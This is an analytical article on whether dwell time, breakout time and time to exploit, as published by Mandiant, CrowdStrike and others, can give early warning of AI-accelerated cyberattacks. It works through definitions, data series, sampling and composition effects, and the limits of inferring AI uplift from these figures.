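# Dwell time, breakout time and time to exploit as early warnings of AI-driven cyberattack

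## The three measures and the inference drawn from them

Dwell time, breakout time and time to exploit measure how quickly computer intrusions unfold. Dwell time is the number of days from the start of a compromise to its detection. Breakout time is the time from an intruder's first access to the first move onto another machine in the same network. Time to exploit is the time from the disclosure of a software flaw, or the release of the vendor's patch, to the first known attack that uses the flaw. Security companies publish a median or an average for each, usually once a year, and defenders use them to judge how fast they have to react.

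Since attackers took up large language models, security companies have also cited these figures as evidence that AI is speeding attackers up. In a white paper on defence against AI-driven threats, Google describes AI-equipped attackers and a "plummeting" time to exploit in the same passage. If the companies are right, governments and AI developers already have a warning system, because the figures are public and CrowdStrike's breakout series goes back to 2018. Whether they are right depends on what each figure measures and on some assumptions not stated in the headlines.

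### One intrusion from start to finish

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a criminal group attacks a manufacturer's file-sharing server with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the criminals can demand payment for the key.

| Date | Event | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The vendor discloses a flaw in the server software and releases a patch | Time to exploit starts |
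| 4 March | Somebody, somewhere, first uses the flaw in an attack | Time to exploit stops: 3 days |
| 20 March, 09:00 | The group enters the manufacturer's unpatched server | Dwell time and breakout time start |
| 20 March, 09:40 | The group reaches a second machine | Breakout time stops: 40 minutes |
| 22 March | The group copies files out | |
| 25 March | The group encrypts the servers and leaves a ransom note, from which the manufacturer learns of the attack | Dwell time stops: 5 days |

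Time to exploit is a property of the flaw. In this example it ended with an exploit against another victim, sixteen days before the group reached the manufacturer. Dwell time and breakout time describe a single intrusion. An intrusion that begins when an employee gives away a password over the telephone has a dwell time and perhaps a breakout time, but it adds nothing to the statistics on time to exploit. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the yearly review by Google's incident response firm Mandiant, reports that 32% of intrusions in 2025 began with an exploit. Time to exploit is therefore relevant to how attackers got in for about a third of Mandiant's cases.

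CrowdStrike, a US company that sells security software for computers and servers, introduced breakout time in 2018. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) lists the steps it covers: the intruder gains a foothold, explores the network, obtains higher privileges, steals credentials and then moves to another system, known as lateral movement. CrowdStrike (2026) still uses the same start and end points. An intruder has no breakout time if defenders stop them on the first machine or if they find everything worth stealing there.

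Reed (2023) gives the usual definition of dwell time: the median number of days an attacker is present in a target's environment before detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) states that organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the firm's 2025 investigations, outsiders alerted them in 34%, and the attackers alerted them in 14%. Attackers alerted the victim in 44% of ransomware cases, since they have to announce themselves to demand a ransom, and in those cases they decide when the dwell time ends.

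In some intrusions, one criminal group breaks in and a second takes over the access. Mandiant publishes the interval between the two events as hand-off time.

None of the measures in the table starts or ends on 22 March, the day the files are stolen. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) cites a figure for the time from first access to data theft, which was 72 minutes in the fastest cases handled by Unit 42, the incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Detection does not end an intrusion either. On 21 September 2026 attackers took over the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, and the institute says AI agents ran the rest of the attack. By the institute's own published timings, which Columbus reports, it detected the attack in 19 minutes, which would round to a dwell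 time of zero days. It took 19 hours to mount a first response (some of the volunteers' work required them to meet in person) and nine more hours to contain the attack.

### Flaws, patches and where the clock starts

Time to exploit needs two dates, and both are less firm than they look.

The starting date usually comes from the CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives every publicly known flaw an identifier. Numbering authorities, many of them software vendors, assign the identifier and publish a record with a description and at least one public reference. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* describe publishing the record as ideally part of the flaw's first public disclosure, so analysts often use the record's date as the disclosure date. But the record is sometimes published later. The CVE Program's *Terminology* uses "Reserved but Public"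 for an identifier that already appears in public sources while its record still lacks details. Measuring from the record's date then makes the time to exploit look too short.

Analysts may also measure time to exploit from the release of the patch. In *Think Fast*, Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) examined 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019 and found that vendors released the patch on the day of disclosure in 59% of cases, with an average gap of about nine days. One Microsoft Windows flaw became public in December 2018 and was patched in May 2019. If attackers had first used it in February, the time to exploit would have been two months counted from disclosure, or minus three months counted from the patch. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* explains that Mandiant counts from the patch, and Mandiant's latest average is negative.

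CrowdStrike has used another starting point, the day somebody publishes a proof of concept (code that shows how to exploit the flaw). SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) gives an example in which the choice of starting point hardly matters. The maintainers of React Server Components, a widely used web technology, disclosed and patched a flaw nicknamed React2Shell on 3 December 2025. Working exploit code appeared the next day, and two China-linked groups were attacking within 24 hours.

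The patch date also separates zero-days from n-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. An n-day is a flaw that attackers first exploited after the patch came out. Mandiant's definition, given in the forum post *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), does not count flaws in products past the end of their supported life as zero-days. Under either definition, a flaw can be public for weeks and still become a zero-day if attackers exploit it before the vendor releases a patch.

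Time to exploit ends at the first known attack, so the measure depends on what somebody noticed and recorded. Analysts often use the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency; firms such as VulnCheck keep their own. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing: the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and the affected organisation has a clear remedy. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even against a honeypot (a decoy machine), but scanning for vulnerable systems and publishing a proof of concept do not. Metrick and colleagues warned that first-exploitation dates are often not public and that some attacks probably preceded the first recorded one.

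### Who collects the figures

The figures are by-products of other work rather than measurements from a random sample of intrusions, and each kind of work covers a different selection of cases.

Mandiant's data come from clients who hire it to investigate a breach. The 2026 edition covers targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated between 1 January and 31 December 2025, which Kutscher counts as more than 500,000 hours of work. The data leave out victims who never notice an intrusion or who deal with it alone.

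CrowdStrike sees a different population because its software runs on customers' machines and reports activity there whether or not anything serious follows. The company based its 2018 ranking of attackers on more than 30,000 breach attempts that it had stopped, but the averages in that ranking cover only intrusions in which it detected lateral movement and could attribute the attack. CrowdStrike's yearly threat-hunting review, which is separate from the report that carries breakout time, used to count only intrusions with a human at the keyboard. SiliconANGLE reports that the 2026 edition adds automated attacks. CrowdStrike has a good reason for the change, because attackers now automate more, but the new totals are not directly comparable with the old ones.

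Catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities and counts of zero-days are based largely on reports. CISA gets its evidence from researchers, vendors, partners and commercial threat-intelligence subscriptions, according to SC Media. Charrier and colleagues combine Google's research with public reporting that they cannot always confirm. They counted 14 zero-days in 2025 in edge devices, the routers and security appliances at the border of a network. They think the true number is probably higher, because most such devices cannot run detection software.

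### What AI adds

Offensive uplift is what attackers achieve with AI beyond what the same attackers would achieve without it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate this difference by first modeling each type of attack with little or no use of AI, then asking experts how much the numbers change once attackers have AI.

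Let A be this year's average breakout time, L last year's, and B the average that this year's attackers would have needed without AI. The uplift in speed from AI is B − A, but the headline figure from a yearly series is L − A. The two are equal only when B equals L, meaning that nothing but AI changed the average during the year. Suppose the average falls from 60 minutes to 30, but the same attackers would have needed 35 without AI because they had bought better stolen passwords. The headline figure is then a 30-minute drop, while the uplift from AI is five minutes. Nobody observes B, so Murray and colleagues had to reconstruct their baseline from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review.

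Uplift can take the form of speed, scale or skill. Speed means carrying out the same attack in less time. Scale means more attacks from the same people, which Murray and colleagues call volume uplift. Skill means succeeding at attacks that would otherwise have failed or been beyond the attackers' reach. It roughly matches what they call efficacy uplift (a higher chance of success) and target uplift (larger and better-defended victims). Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, told Columbus that human intruders issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. "This is not using new and unseen exploits," he said. On his account, the agents add speed and scale but little new skill.

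The three measures reflect these forms unevenly. If a group ran ten times as many attacks at its old pace, average breakout time would not change. Gains in skill can even raise the average as the danger grows, if AI lets beginners complete intrusions that used to defeat them and they work more slowly than professionals. Murray and colleagues calculate risk from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success, none of which is a duration. Speed adds to the expected damage only where it changes one of these factors, for example when a faster intruder gets away before a defender can step in.

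### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the event it is meant to signal, a coincident indicator changes with it, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. A barometer falls some hours before a storm, umbrellas go up as the rain starts, and the cellar is wet the next morning. All three are good evidence of a storm, but only the barometer leaves time to prepare.

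An early warning of AI-driven cyberattack would need to anticipate attackers gaining substantial added ability. A measure that times real intrusions cannot reflect that ability until attackers have used it on victims, so at best it changes at the same time as the harm occurs. It could still give early warning of worse harm if a few capable groups adopt a technique before many others do. Publication adds further delay. For example, an intrusion from January 2025 entered CrowdStrike's public average in late February 2026.

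### The inference in four premises

We need four premises to conclude, from a change in dwell time, breakout time or time to exploit, that AI is making attackers more capable and that we learned this in time to act.

1. The figure measures what it is said to measure, on comparable cases each year.
2. A shorter time means stronger attackers.
3. AI is a main cause of the change.
4. The signal arrives early enough to act on.

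The argument depends on all four premises, so moderate confidence in each justifies much less confidence in the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 41%.

Premise 1 can fail because the mix of cases has changed or because people confuse what a number measures. On 24 February 2026, CrowdStrike used the figure 42% in two senses. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) gave it as the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before public disclosure, but in a blog post it gave 42% as the yearly increase in such cases.

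An early problem for premise 2 emerged in 2019, when CrowdStrike conceded that breakout time varies widely with defenders' capabilities, because an intruder moves faster through a badly kept network. The company expected such differences to matter less across its many customers. It is also unclear whether a shorter dwell time indicates a more capable attacker, since it may reflect a hasty attacker or an alert defender, and the most capable spies try to make dwell time long.

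The publishers of the figures disagree about premise 3. CrowdStrike credits AI with much of the acceleration, whereas Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Whether premise 4 holds depends on who is supposed to act. A security team can shorten its response time within months of reading a report, but a government that wants safeguards in place before a model's release needs the signal before attackers have the model.

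Public statements about breakout time help explain why people accept all four at once. Meyers called it "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed", and CrowdStrike's press release combined the measurement with a cause in one sentence: "As AI accelerated attacks, the average eCrime breakout time fell to 29 minutes".

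## Dwell time: how long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's dwell-time series begins in 2011, seven years before CrowdStrike's breakout-time series. Intruders went unnoticed for longer in 2025 than in 2024, while breakout time and time to exploit have been falling.

Mandiant publishes the median dwell time of the year's cases, so a few very long intrusions don't distort the figure as they would an average. The date of detection is usually easy to establish from an alert, a call from the police or a ransom note. Investigators have to infer the start date, and in practice they use the earliest evidence of malicious activity they can find. Mandiant assigns each case to the year in which it identified the attack, even if the break-in happened earlier.

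### The series from 2011 to 2025

Kutscher gives the following medians, in days. Separate figures for internal discovery (by the victim) and external notification start in 2015.

| Year | All cases | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | | |
| 2012 | 243 | | |
| 2013 | 229 | | |
| 2014 | 205 | | |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 |
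| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 |

The introduction to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) describes the rise in median dwell time from 10 to 11 days in 2024 as the first since the yearly review began, although the table in the same document shows a rise from 99 to 101 days in 2017. The timing of the long decline matters more than these small rises for judging AI's effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the median for that year was already 16 days, 96% below the 2011 figure. Attackers' use of chatbots cannot explain that decline. Since then the median has stayed between 10 and 16 days.

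In every year with separate figures, victims who discovered an intrusion themselves did so sooner than those who heard of it from someone else. The share of intrusions that victims discovered themselves rose from 6% in 2011 to 52% in 2025, which explains part of the long decline in median dwell time. The rest must have another cause, because the median also fell steeply within each group.

The median dwell time for intrusions discovered through external notification rose from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025, probably because Mandiant changed what it counts as external. For 2024, it included both warnings from outside bodies, such as the police or a security company, and ransom notes from the attackers. Kutscher (2025), in *M-Trends 2025*, gives medians of 26 days for the outside bodies and 5 for the attackers. The 2026 edition counts only warnings from outside bodies as external and lists attackers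 separately. On that narrower definition, the median hardly changed, from 26 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025.

### Two ways to stop the clock

An intrusion comes to light because somebody finds the intruder or because the intruder announces it. Let D be the number of days that the victim or an outside body would need to find the intruder, and R the number of days until the intruder sends a ransom demand. Dwell time is whichever is smaller:

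dwell time = min(D, R)

Spies don't send ransom demands, so their dwell time is the time the victim takes to detect them. Extortionists often reveal themselves before they are detected. Suppose a company would take 30 days to notice a criminal group, but the group encrypts its servers on day 5, making the dwell time 5 days. If a similar group attacks a similar company a year later and encrypts the servers on day 3, the dwell time falls to 3 days, even though the company would still have needed 30 to notice. Nobody can observe the 30 days, because the ransom note arrives first. Where such cases are common, a falling median dwell time may mean that criminals are acting sooner, and may show little about detection.

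Kutscher reports that the median dwell time in the ransomware cases of 2025 was 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, 8 when an outside body warned the victim, and 12 when the victim discovered the intrusion. Mandiant points out that extortionists benefit from turning an intrusion into money quickly.

*M-Trends 2024* (Kutscher, 2024) names ransomware as one of the factors that helped drive dwell time down in the year the median reached 10 days. The distribution of dwell times gives an idea of how strong the effect is.

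| Dwell time | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware, 2025 | Other intrusions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week or less | 45.1% | 41.5% | 48.1% | 40.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 17.6% | 20.1% | 29.6% | 18.7% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 23.9% | 26.7% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| More than 6 months | 13.4% | 11.6% | 3.7% | 12.9% |

Ransomware shortened the overall median dwell time only modestly in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 it made up 13% of cases, with a median of 9 days. Excluding it lowers the share of intrusions that ended within a week from 41.5% to 40.5%, which would lengthen the overall median by about a day. The effect was larger in 2024, when ransomware made up 21% of cases and 56.5% of those ended within a week. These figures imply that about 42% of other intrusions ended within a week, and that the median would be two or three days longer without ransomware.

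Median dwell time in ransomware cases also rose. It was 6 days in 2024, according to Cybernexum's *M-Trends 2025* (2025), a secondary summary of Mandiant's findings, and 9 days in 2025. Any increase in extortionists' speed due to AI in 2025 does not show in these figures. One reason may be that victims discovered the intruders themselves in 41% of ransomware cases, up from 30%. Those cases tend to last longer than the ones that end with a ransom note, so a larger share of them can raise the median.

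### Why the median rose in 2025

Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to spies and North Korean IT workers, who both want to stay for a long time. The IT workers use false or stolen identities to get remote jobs and earn money for the North Korean regime. They keep earning until they are noticed, and several lasted more than a year. The median dwell time was 122 days for each group.

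In announcing the same figures, Kutscher gave a different reason, "growing sophistication, particularly in evading defenses". That would mean spies had become better at hiding, whereas Mandiant could have taken on more espionage cases without any attacker having improved.

The published evidence leans towards a change in the mix of cases as the explanation for the increase in dwell time. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups that Mandiant encountered in its investigations, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. These are shares of groups, and one group can account for many cases. Malicious insiders, most of them North Korean IT workers, accounted for 5% of intrusions with a known entry route in 2024 and 6% in 2025, so the IT workers probably contributed little to the increase in dwell time, even if they raise its overall level. The share of intrusions lasting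 more than six months fell, and the growth came in those lasting between one week and six months.

The decline in ransomware explains some of the rise in dwell time. The share of intrusions that ended within a week fell by 3.6 percentage points. If ransomware and other intrusions had each kept their 2024 proportion of short cases, the drop in ransomware from 21% to 13% of the total would have lowered that share by about 1.1 points. The remaining 2.5 points came from longer dwell times in both groups. Dwell times in the non-ransomware group may have grown because more of those intruders were spies and fewer were ordinary criminals.

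Chance could also account for much of the change. Mandiant gives its sample size in hours of work, but its 2025 percentages are consistent with 412 investigations, 54 of them involving ransomware. With about 400 cases in each year, a difference of 3.6 percentage points or more would occur roughly three times in ten even if nothing had changed. This estimate assumes that the cases are independent, but a single campaign can produce many of them, so the true probability is probably higher. Each day near the median accounts for only about 1% of cases, so a shift of a few percentage points is enough to move the median by three days.

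According to Kutscher, median dwell time rose by 2 days in the Americas, to 12, but fell by 7 days in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, to 20. North Korean IT workers were among the intruders Mandiant encountered most often in the Americas.

### A change of mix with no change in behaviour

A composition effect can produce the whole rise from 11 to 14 days. Suppose all intruders are either extortionists or spies, and neither kind ever changes. Half of the extortionists come to light within 6 days, half of the remainder within another 6 days, and so on. This pattern is an exponential distribution with a median of 6 days. The spies follow the same pattern with a median of 60 days. If p is the extortionists' share of all cases, the share of intruders still undetected after t days is

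p × 2^(−t/6) + (1 − p) × 2^(−t/60)

The overall median is the value of t at which this expression equals one half.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionists' share of cases | 63.4% | 53.8% |
| Overall median | 11 days | 14 days |
| Extortionists still undetected at the overall median | 28% | 20% |
| Spies still undetected at the overall median | 88% | 85% |

In year 1, 28% of the extortionists and 88% of the spies remain undetected after 11 days. Together, these undetected intruders make up half of all intruders, so the median dwell time is 11 days. In year 2 there are more spies, and the median rises to 14 days.

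The extortionists' share has fallen by less than ten percentage points, attackers have no new tools, and defenders are no worse at their work. But someone who saw only the overall median could not tell this apart from every intruder learning to stay hidden 27% longer.

The example is simpler than Mandiant's data, in which ransomware cases did become longer. But the shift in shares it needs is realistic in size. In 2025, ransomware's share of cases fell by 8 percentage points, and the share of financially motivated groups fell by 14.

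### Intrusions older than the logs

The start date of the longest intrusions is uncertain. A suspected Chinese espionage group installed BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that gives an intruder continuing remote access, on network appliances that cannot run detection software. From there, the group used valid passwords, probably captured on the appliance, to reach the servers that manage an organisation's virtual machines (computers that exist only as software). It copied sensitive virtual machines and took passwords and data from the copies without switching them on, so the security software on the originals raised no alarm. The stolen passwords allowed the group to pass for system administrators.

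Kutscher reports that BRICKSTORM cases had an average dwell time of 393 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days to save money, so when they discover an intruder after 393 days, the logs from roughly the first ten months are gone. Some organisations keep logs for 360 days, which is still too short for the average case. Detailed recordings of activity on individual machines typically last 7 to 30 days. Logs kept for 90 days are also too short for the median espionage case, which had a dwell time of 122 days.

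Investigators can sometimes date a break-in from traces other than logs, such as files on a device. Skilled intruders make this harder by falsifying file dates and deleting log entries. If the oldest surviving trace is more recent than the break-in, the recorded dwell time is too short. Missing logs also make it harder to tell how the intruder got in. Mandiant could not determine the entry route for 34% of the intrusions it investigated in 2024 and saw this as a sign of possible gaps in logging and detection.

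These errors have little effect on the median dwell time of 14 days, because a case recorded as 90 days instead of 393 is above the median either way. The median would also not change if the group behind BRICKSTORM learned to hide for 600 days. A warning system for advanced attackers should detect such a change, so it cannot rely on median dwell time.

An intrusion enters the data only when it is discovered, often in a later year, so defenders who get better at finding old intruders can raise the median dwell time. For example, an intrusion that began on 1 February 2024 and went unnoticed for 393 days would count towards the 2025 median. That figure came out on 23 March 2026, the date of the forum post *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (ilantz, 2026).

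### What AI should do to dwell time

An extortionist with AI agents could search a network, copy the files and send the ransom demand sooner, which would reduce R and shorten the dwell time. But faster theft shortens the dwell time only if the thief reveals it or somebody notices. According to Kutscher, Mandiant's red teams, which attack clients with their permission to test their defences, needed five to seven days on average to reach their objectives. A real thief who cut this to one day and then kept quiet could leave the dwell time unchanged, because it is measured up to detection.

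Some criminals keep quiet for a while after breaking in. In August 2025, intruders broke into companies' Oracle business software and stole documents. The extortion emails, which used the name of the CL0P gang, followed in September. Kutscher describes a delay of weeks between break-ins and demands as typical of the group that Google suspects. A victim who noticed nothing before the email arrived would have had a dwell time of weeks, however fast the intruders copied the documents.

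AI can also help intruders hide. Kutscher mentions two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that try to evade detection by querying large language models while they run. If such techniques work, both D and dwell time increase. Defenders who use AI to search their logs reduce D again.

AI could also change the mix of attackers. If it enabled more beginners to take up ransomware, median dwell time would probably fall, since those cases tend to be short, but the median would rise if AI enabled more governments to run long espionage operations.

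AI-driven attacks could therefore lengthen or shorten dwell time, so a change in either direction is weak evidence about AI. The median rose to 14 days in 2025, which commentators can cite as proof that AI helps attackers hide, but they could also have cited a fall to 9 days as proof that AI speeds attackers up.

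## Breakout time: how fast intruders spread

Breakout time should respond to AI more directly than dwell time, because an intruder who works faster reaches a second machine sooner, whether or not anyone detects the intrusion. CrowdStrike's average has fallen every year since 2021, to 29 minutes in 2025. But before 2021 it rose in some years and fell in others, and it covered a different group of intruders.

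CrowdStrike published its first average breakout time, 1 hour 58 minutes for 2017, in its 2018 threat report. CrowdStrike's *Why “Breakout Time” Is Critical to Your Security Strategy* (2018) adds that the company compiled the data from 30 trillion security events. That figure counts events rather than intrusions, so it doesn't show how many intrusions went into the average.

A year later, CrowdStrike argued that breakout time was a better guide to an attacker's ability than malware or zero-days. Anyone with enough money can buy a zero-day, but moving quickly through somebody else's network takes skilled people.

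### The series from 2017 to 2025

CrowdStrike uses "eCrime" to mean crime committed for money. In the table, "all" means the average also includes state-sponsored groups. The figure for July 2020 to June 2021 comes from the company's threat-hunting review, and the others come from its yearly threat report.

| Period | Average breakout time | Intruders covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 h 58 min | All |
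| 2018 | 4 h 37 min | All |
| 2019 | 9 h | All |
| 2020 | 4 h 28 min | Unclear |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | 1 h 32 min | eCrime |
| 2021 | 1 h 38 min | eCrime |
| 2022 | 1 h 24 min | eCrime |
| 2023 | 1 h 2 min | eCrime |
| 2024 | 48 min | eCrime |
| 2025 | 29 min | eCrime |

TechTarget reported that CrowdStrike called the 2018 rise in breakout time "a good thing". According to SC Media, the company said the rise might have occurred because it was seeing more attackers who moved slowly and because more organisations had installed modern security software.

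The average almost doubled again in 2019. CrowdStrike's *2020 Global Threat Report* (2020) attributes this to a sharp increase in eCrime and finds no major change in the pace of state-sponsored groups. Criminals were by far the slowest intruders in 2018, averaging more than nine hours, while Russian state groups averaged under 19 minutes. A larger share of criminals would therefore raise the overall average.

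The change of mix probably doesn't explain the whole rise. CrowdStrike's *2021 Global Threat Report* (2021) puts the criminals' share at 69% of the hands-on intrusions that the company could attribute in 2019. Suppose state groups averaged four hours, roughly the Chinese groups' time in 2018. For the overall average to reach nine hours, the criminals must have averaged more than eleven:

0.69 × 11.25 + 0.31 × 4 ≈ 9

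So the criminals themselves seem to have slowed down, unless the cases behind the average had a very different mix from the attributed intrusions.

The average breakout time halved in 2020, to 4 hours 28 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020* (2021). The criminals' share grew to 79% that year, which on CrowdStrike's earlier reasoning should have raised the average further. It is unclear whether the figure covers all intruders or only criminals, but criminals must have sped up either way. If it covers everyone, the criminals' average was at most about 5 hours 40 minutes, because a longer average across 79% of cases would push the overall average above 4 hours 28 minutes even if all the others took no time. Tom Etheridge, who ran CrowdStrike's services business, attributed the speed to readily available malware, outdated antivirus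 software and overworked security staff.

### The switch to eCrime

In September 2021 CrowdStrike announced an average breakout time of 1 hour 32 minutes, "a threefold decrease from 2020". When it announced the decrease, CrowdStrike did not mention that the new figure covered only eCrime. TechTarget (2021) reported a 67% fall from 4 hours 37 minutes "in 2020", but that figure was the published average for 2018.

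The next yearly report put the 2021 average at 1 hour 38 minutes, slightly above the 2020 average, according to IT World Canada's *Hackers move from initial compromise to a second host in 90 minutes* (2022). That 2020 average fits the 1 hour 32 minutes from the threat-hunting review, whose twelve months began in July 2020, and cannot be the 4 hours 28 minutes. Within about a year, readers could find two averages for 2020, one nearly three times the other.

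Limiting the average to criminals cannot by itself have caused the fall, because criminals were the slowest group in 2018 and leaving out everybody else should have made the average longer. Among criminals alone, average breakout time fell from more than nine hours in 2018 to 98 minutes in 2021, a drop of over 80% in three years. It fell by another 70% in the four years from 2021 to 2025. CrowdStrike may have selected cases differently in 2018, when it ranked only attributed intrusions, but in the published figures criminals sped up more before ChatGPT than after it.

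The full record rises for two years, falls sharply for two and then declines gradually, but a chart that begins in 2021 shows only a steady decline. In early 2020, an analyst with three data points, each roughly double the one before, could have concluded that attackers were getting slower every year. Comparing only the first and last figures also hides the rise and fall, and it compares an average for all intruders with one for criminals. Columbus does this when he puts the first figure, 1 hour 58 minutes, beside the 29 minutes for eCrime.

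Reporting criminals separately keeps the average from shifting when the mix of criminals and spies changes. But the average now omits spies, who include some of the most capable attackers. Russian state groups had an average breakout time of 19 minutes in 2018, so skilled people without large language models were already faster, on average, than the criminals of 2025.

### Cases the average leaves out

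In the twelve months to June 2022, CrowdStrike found more than 77,000 potential intrusions at various stages. Its average breakout time can include only those that spread, and only when the company can work out both when the breakout time started and when it ended. Defenders have more time to catch slow intruders on the first machine, so the cases in the average are probably faster than intrusions in general.

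Many thefts from cloud services never involve a second machine. SiliconANGLE describes two criminal groups that phone an employee, steer them to a fake login page, then use the stolen login to open the company's online applications and copy the data. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in one such case, the group it calls Snarky Spider went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The case has no breakout time in the usual sense, but the victim had less time to react than the 29-minute average suggests.

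Such cases are becoming more common. CrowdStrike counted 37% more intrusions aimed at cloud environments in 2025 than in 2024. If criminals keep moving to online applications, the average breakout time will cover a shrinking share of their attacks.

To time a breakout, CrowdStrike also needs its own software on the machines involved, or some other record of activity there. Even in a customer's network, an intruder may enter through an unmonitored edge device, such as a firewall, and the first visible activity may already be on the second machine. CrowdStrike then either has no breakout time or measures the step from the second machine to the third. The company says that 40% of the vulnerabilities exploited by China-linked groups in 2025 were in edge devices. The eCrime average excludes those groups, but criminals who enter the same way cause the same measurement problem.

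Unlike Mandiant's median dwell time, the breakout figure is an average, so a few slow cases can raise it a lot. Suppose nine intruders take 20 minutes each and a tenth takes 24 hours. The average is 2 hours 42 minutes. If the tenth takes 12 hours the following year, the average falls to 1 hour 30 minutes, even though the other nine are no faster. The median would be 20 minutes in both years. Slow cases like this may explain some of the large swings between 2017 and 2021.

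### The 27-second record

In 2025, CrowdStrike observed a breakout that took 27 seconds, which it described as the fastest it had ever seen. This record can only fall or stay the same, and it tends to fall as the company observes more cases, even if attackers get no faster.

The exponential pattern from the dwell-time example shows how strong this effect can be. If breakout times follow it with an average of m, the expected shortest time among n independent cases is

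m ÷ n

If the average breakout time is 48 minutes, the expected fastest time is 29 seconds among 100 cases and 7 seconds among 400. Real breakout times won't follow the pattern exactly, and even an automated attack needs some time to log in elsewhere. But whatever the pattern, a larger sample is more likely to contain an extremely short case.

By the end of 2020, CrowdStrike's threat hunters were finding four times as many hands-on intrusions as two years earlier, and attempted intrusions rose by 60% in the year to June 2021. If breakout times are exponentially distributed, a fourfold increase in cases would by itself cut the expected fastest time to a quarter.

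A single fast breakout can also happen without AI. An intruder who arrives with an administrator's password and a prepared script could reach a second machine in seconds. The fastest recorded time shows defenders what can happen, but it is weak evidence that attackers in general are getting faster.

### Shorter times and higher speeds

CrowdStrike described the change from 48 to 29 minutes as "a 65% increase in speed". It is equally correct to say that the time became 40% shorter:

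(48 − 29) ÷ 48 ≈ 0.40

48 ÷ 29 ≈ 1.65

Breakout speed is the inverse of breakout time. An intruder who did nothing else could complete 1.25 breakouts an hour at 48 minutes each and about 2.07 at 29 minutes each, which is 65% more. In general, if the time falls by a fraction r, the speed rises by a fraction r ÷ (1 − r).

The gap between the two percentages widens as breakout times get shorter. If the time fell from 29 minutes to 10, it would be 66% shorter and the speed would be 190% higher. If it fell to one minute, it would be 97% shorter and the speed would be 2,800% higher, although defenders would lose only nine more minutes. Minutes are more useful than either percentage to a defender who needs to know how much time is left.

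### The 1-10-60 rule

CrowdStrike used breakout time to set a target for defenders, the 1-10-60 rule, which is to detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within 10 and contain it within 60. If these are three successive steps, they take up to 71 minutes. That was shorter than the average breakout time in 2017 (1 hour 58 minutes) and 2022 (84 minutes), but longer than in 2023 (62 minutes). If the whole response has to fit into one hour, the rule became too slow in 2024, when the average dropped to 48 minutes. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Columbus that "1-10-60 is kind of dead."

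A team that always responded in exactly the average breakout time would be too late for most intruders, because in an exponential distribution 63% of cases are shorter than the average. CrowdStrike acknowledged in 2019 that the rule might not be enough against Russian state groups.

Most organisations were far from meeting the target. In survey results published by CrowdStrike, respondents in 2021 estimated that they would need 146 hours to detect an incident, 11 to investigate it and 16 to contain it. The total is more than seven days, about a hundred times the average breakout time for that year. An organisation this slow would have been too late even at the nine-hour average of 2019, so a further fall from 98 minutes to 29 makes little difference to it. The fall matters most to well-equipped teams that respond in about an hour.

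### Time to data theft

In Unit 42's fastest cases, intruders went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes, which Columbus reports was "4x faster than last year". The earlier figure must therefore have been about 4 hours 48 minutes, so the time fell by 75%.

This measure is closer than breakout time to the harm that victims care about. It also suits cloud intrusions, because theft can happen without the intruder reaching a second machine. But Unit 42's 72 minutes describes only the fastest cases, so it could fall even if the typical theft took just as long as before. It also depends on how many cases the company counts among the fastest. CrowdStrike's 2025 data include an intrusion in which theft began within four minutes of first access. This does not contradict Unit 42's figure, because the companies handle different cases and CrowdStrike's figure is a single extreme case.

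The 72 minutes to data theft is also not comparable with CrowdStrike's 29-minute breakout time. After reaching a second machine, an intruder usually still has to find the data and copy it, so time to theft should be longer than breakout time in the same intrusion. Both times fell in the latest year, which makes it less likely that a quirk in one company's method produced the whole change. But this doesn't show that AI was the cause, because better stolen passwords would also shorten both times.

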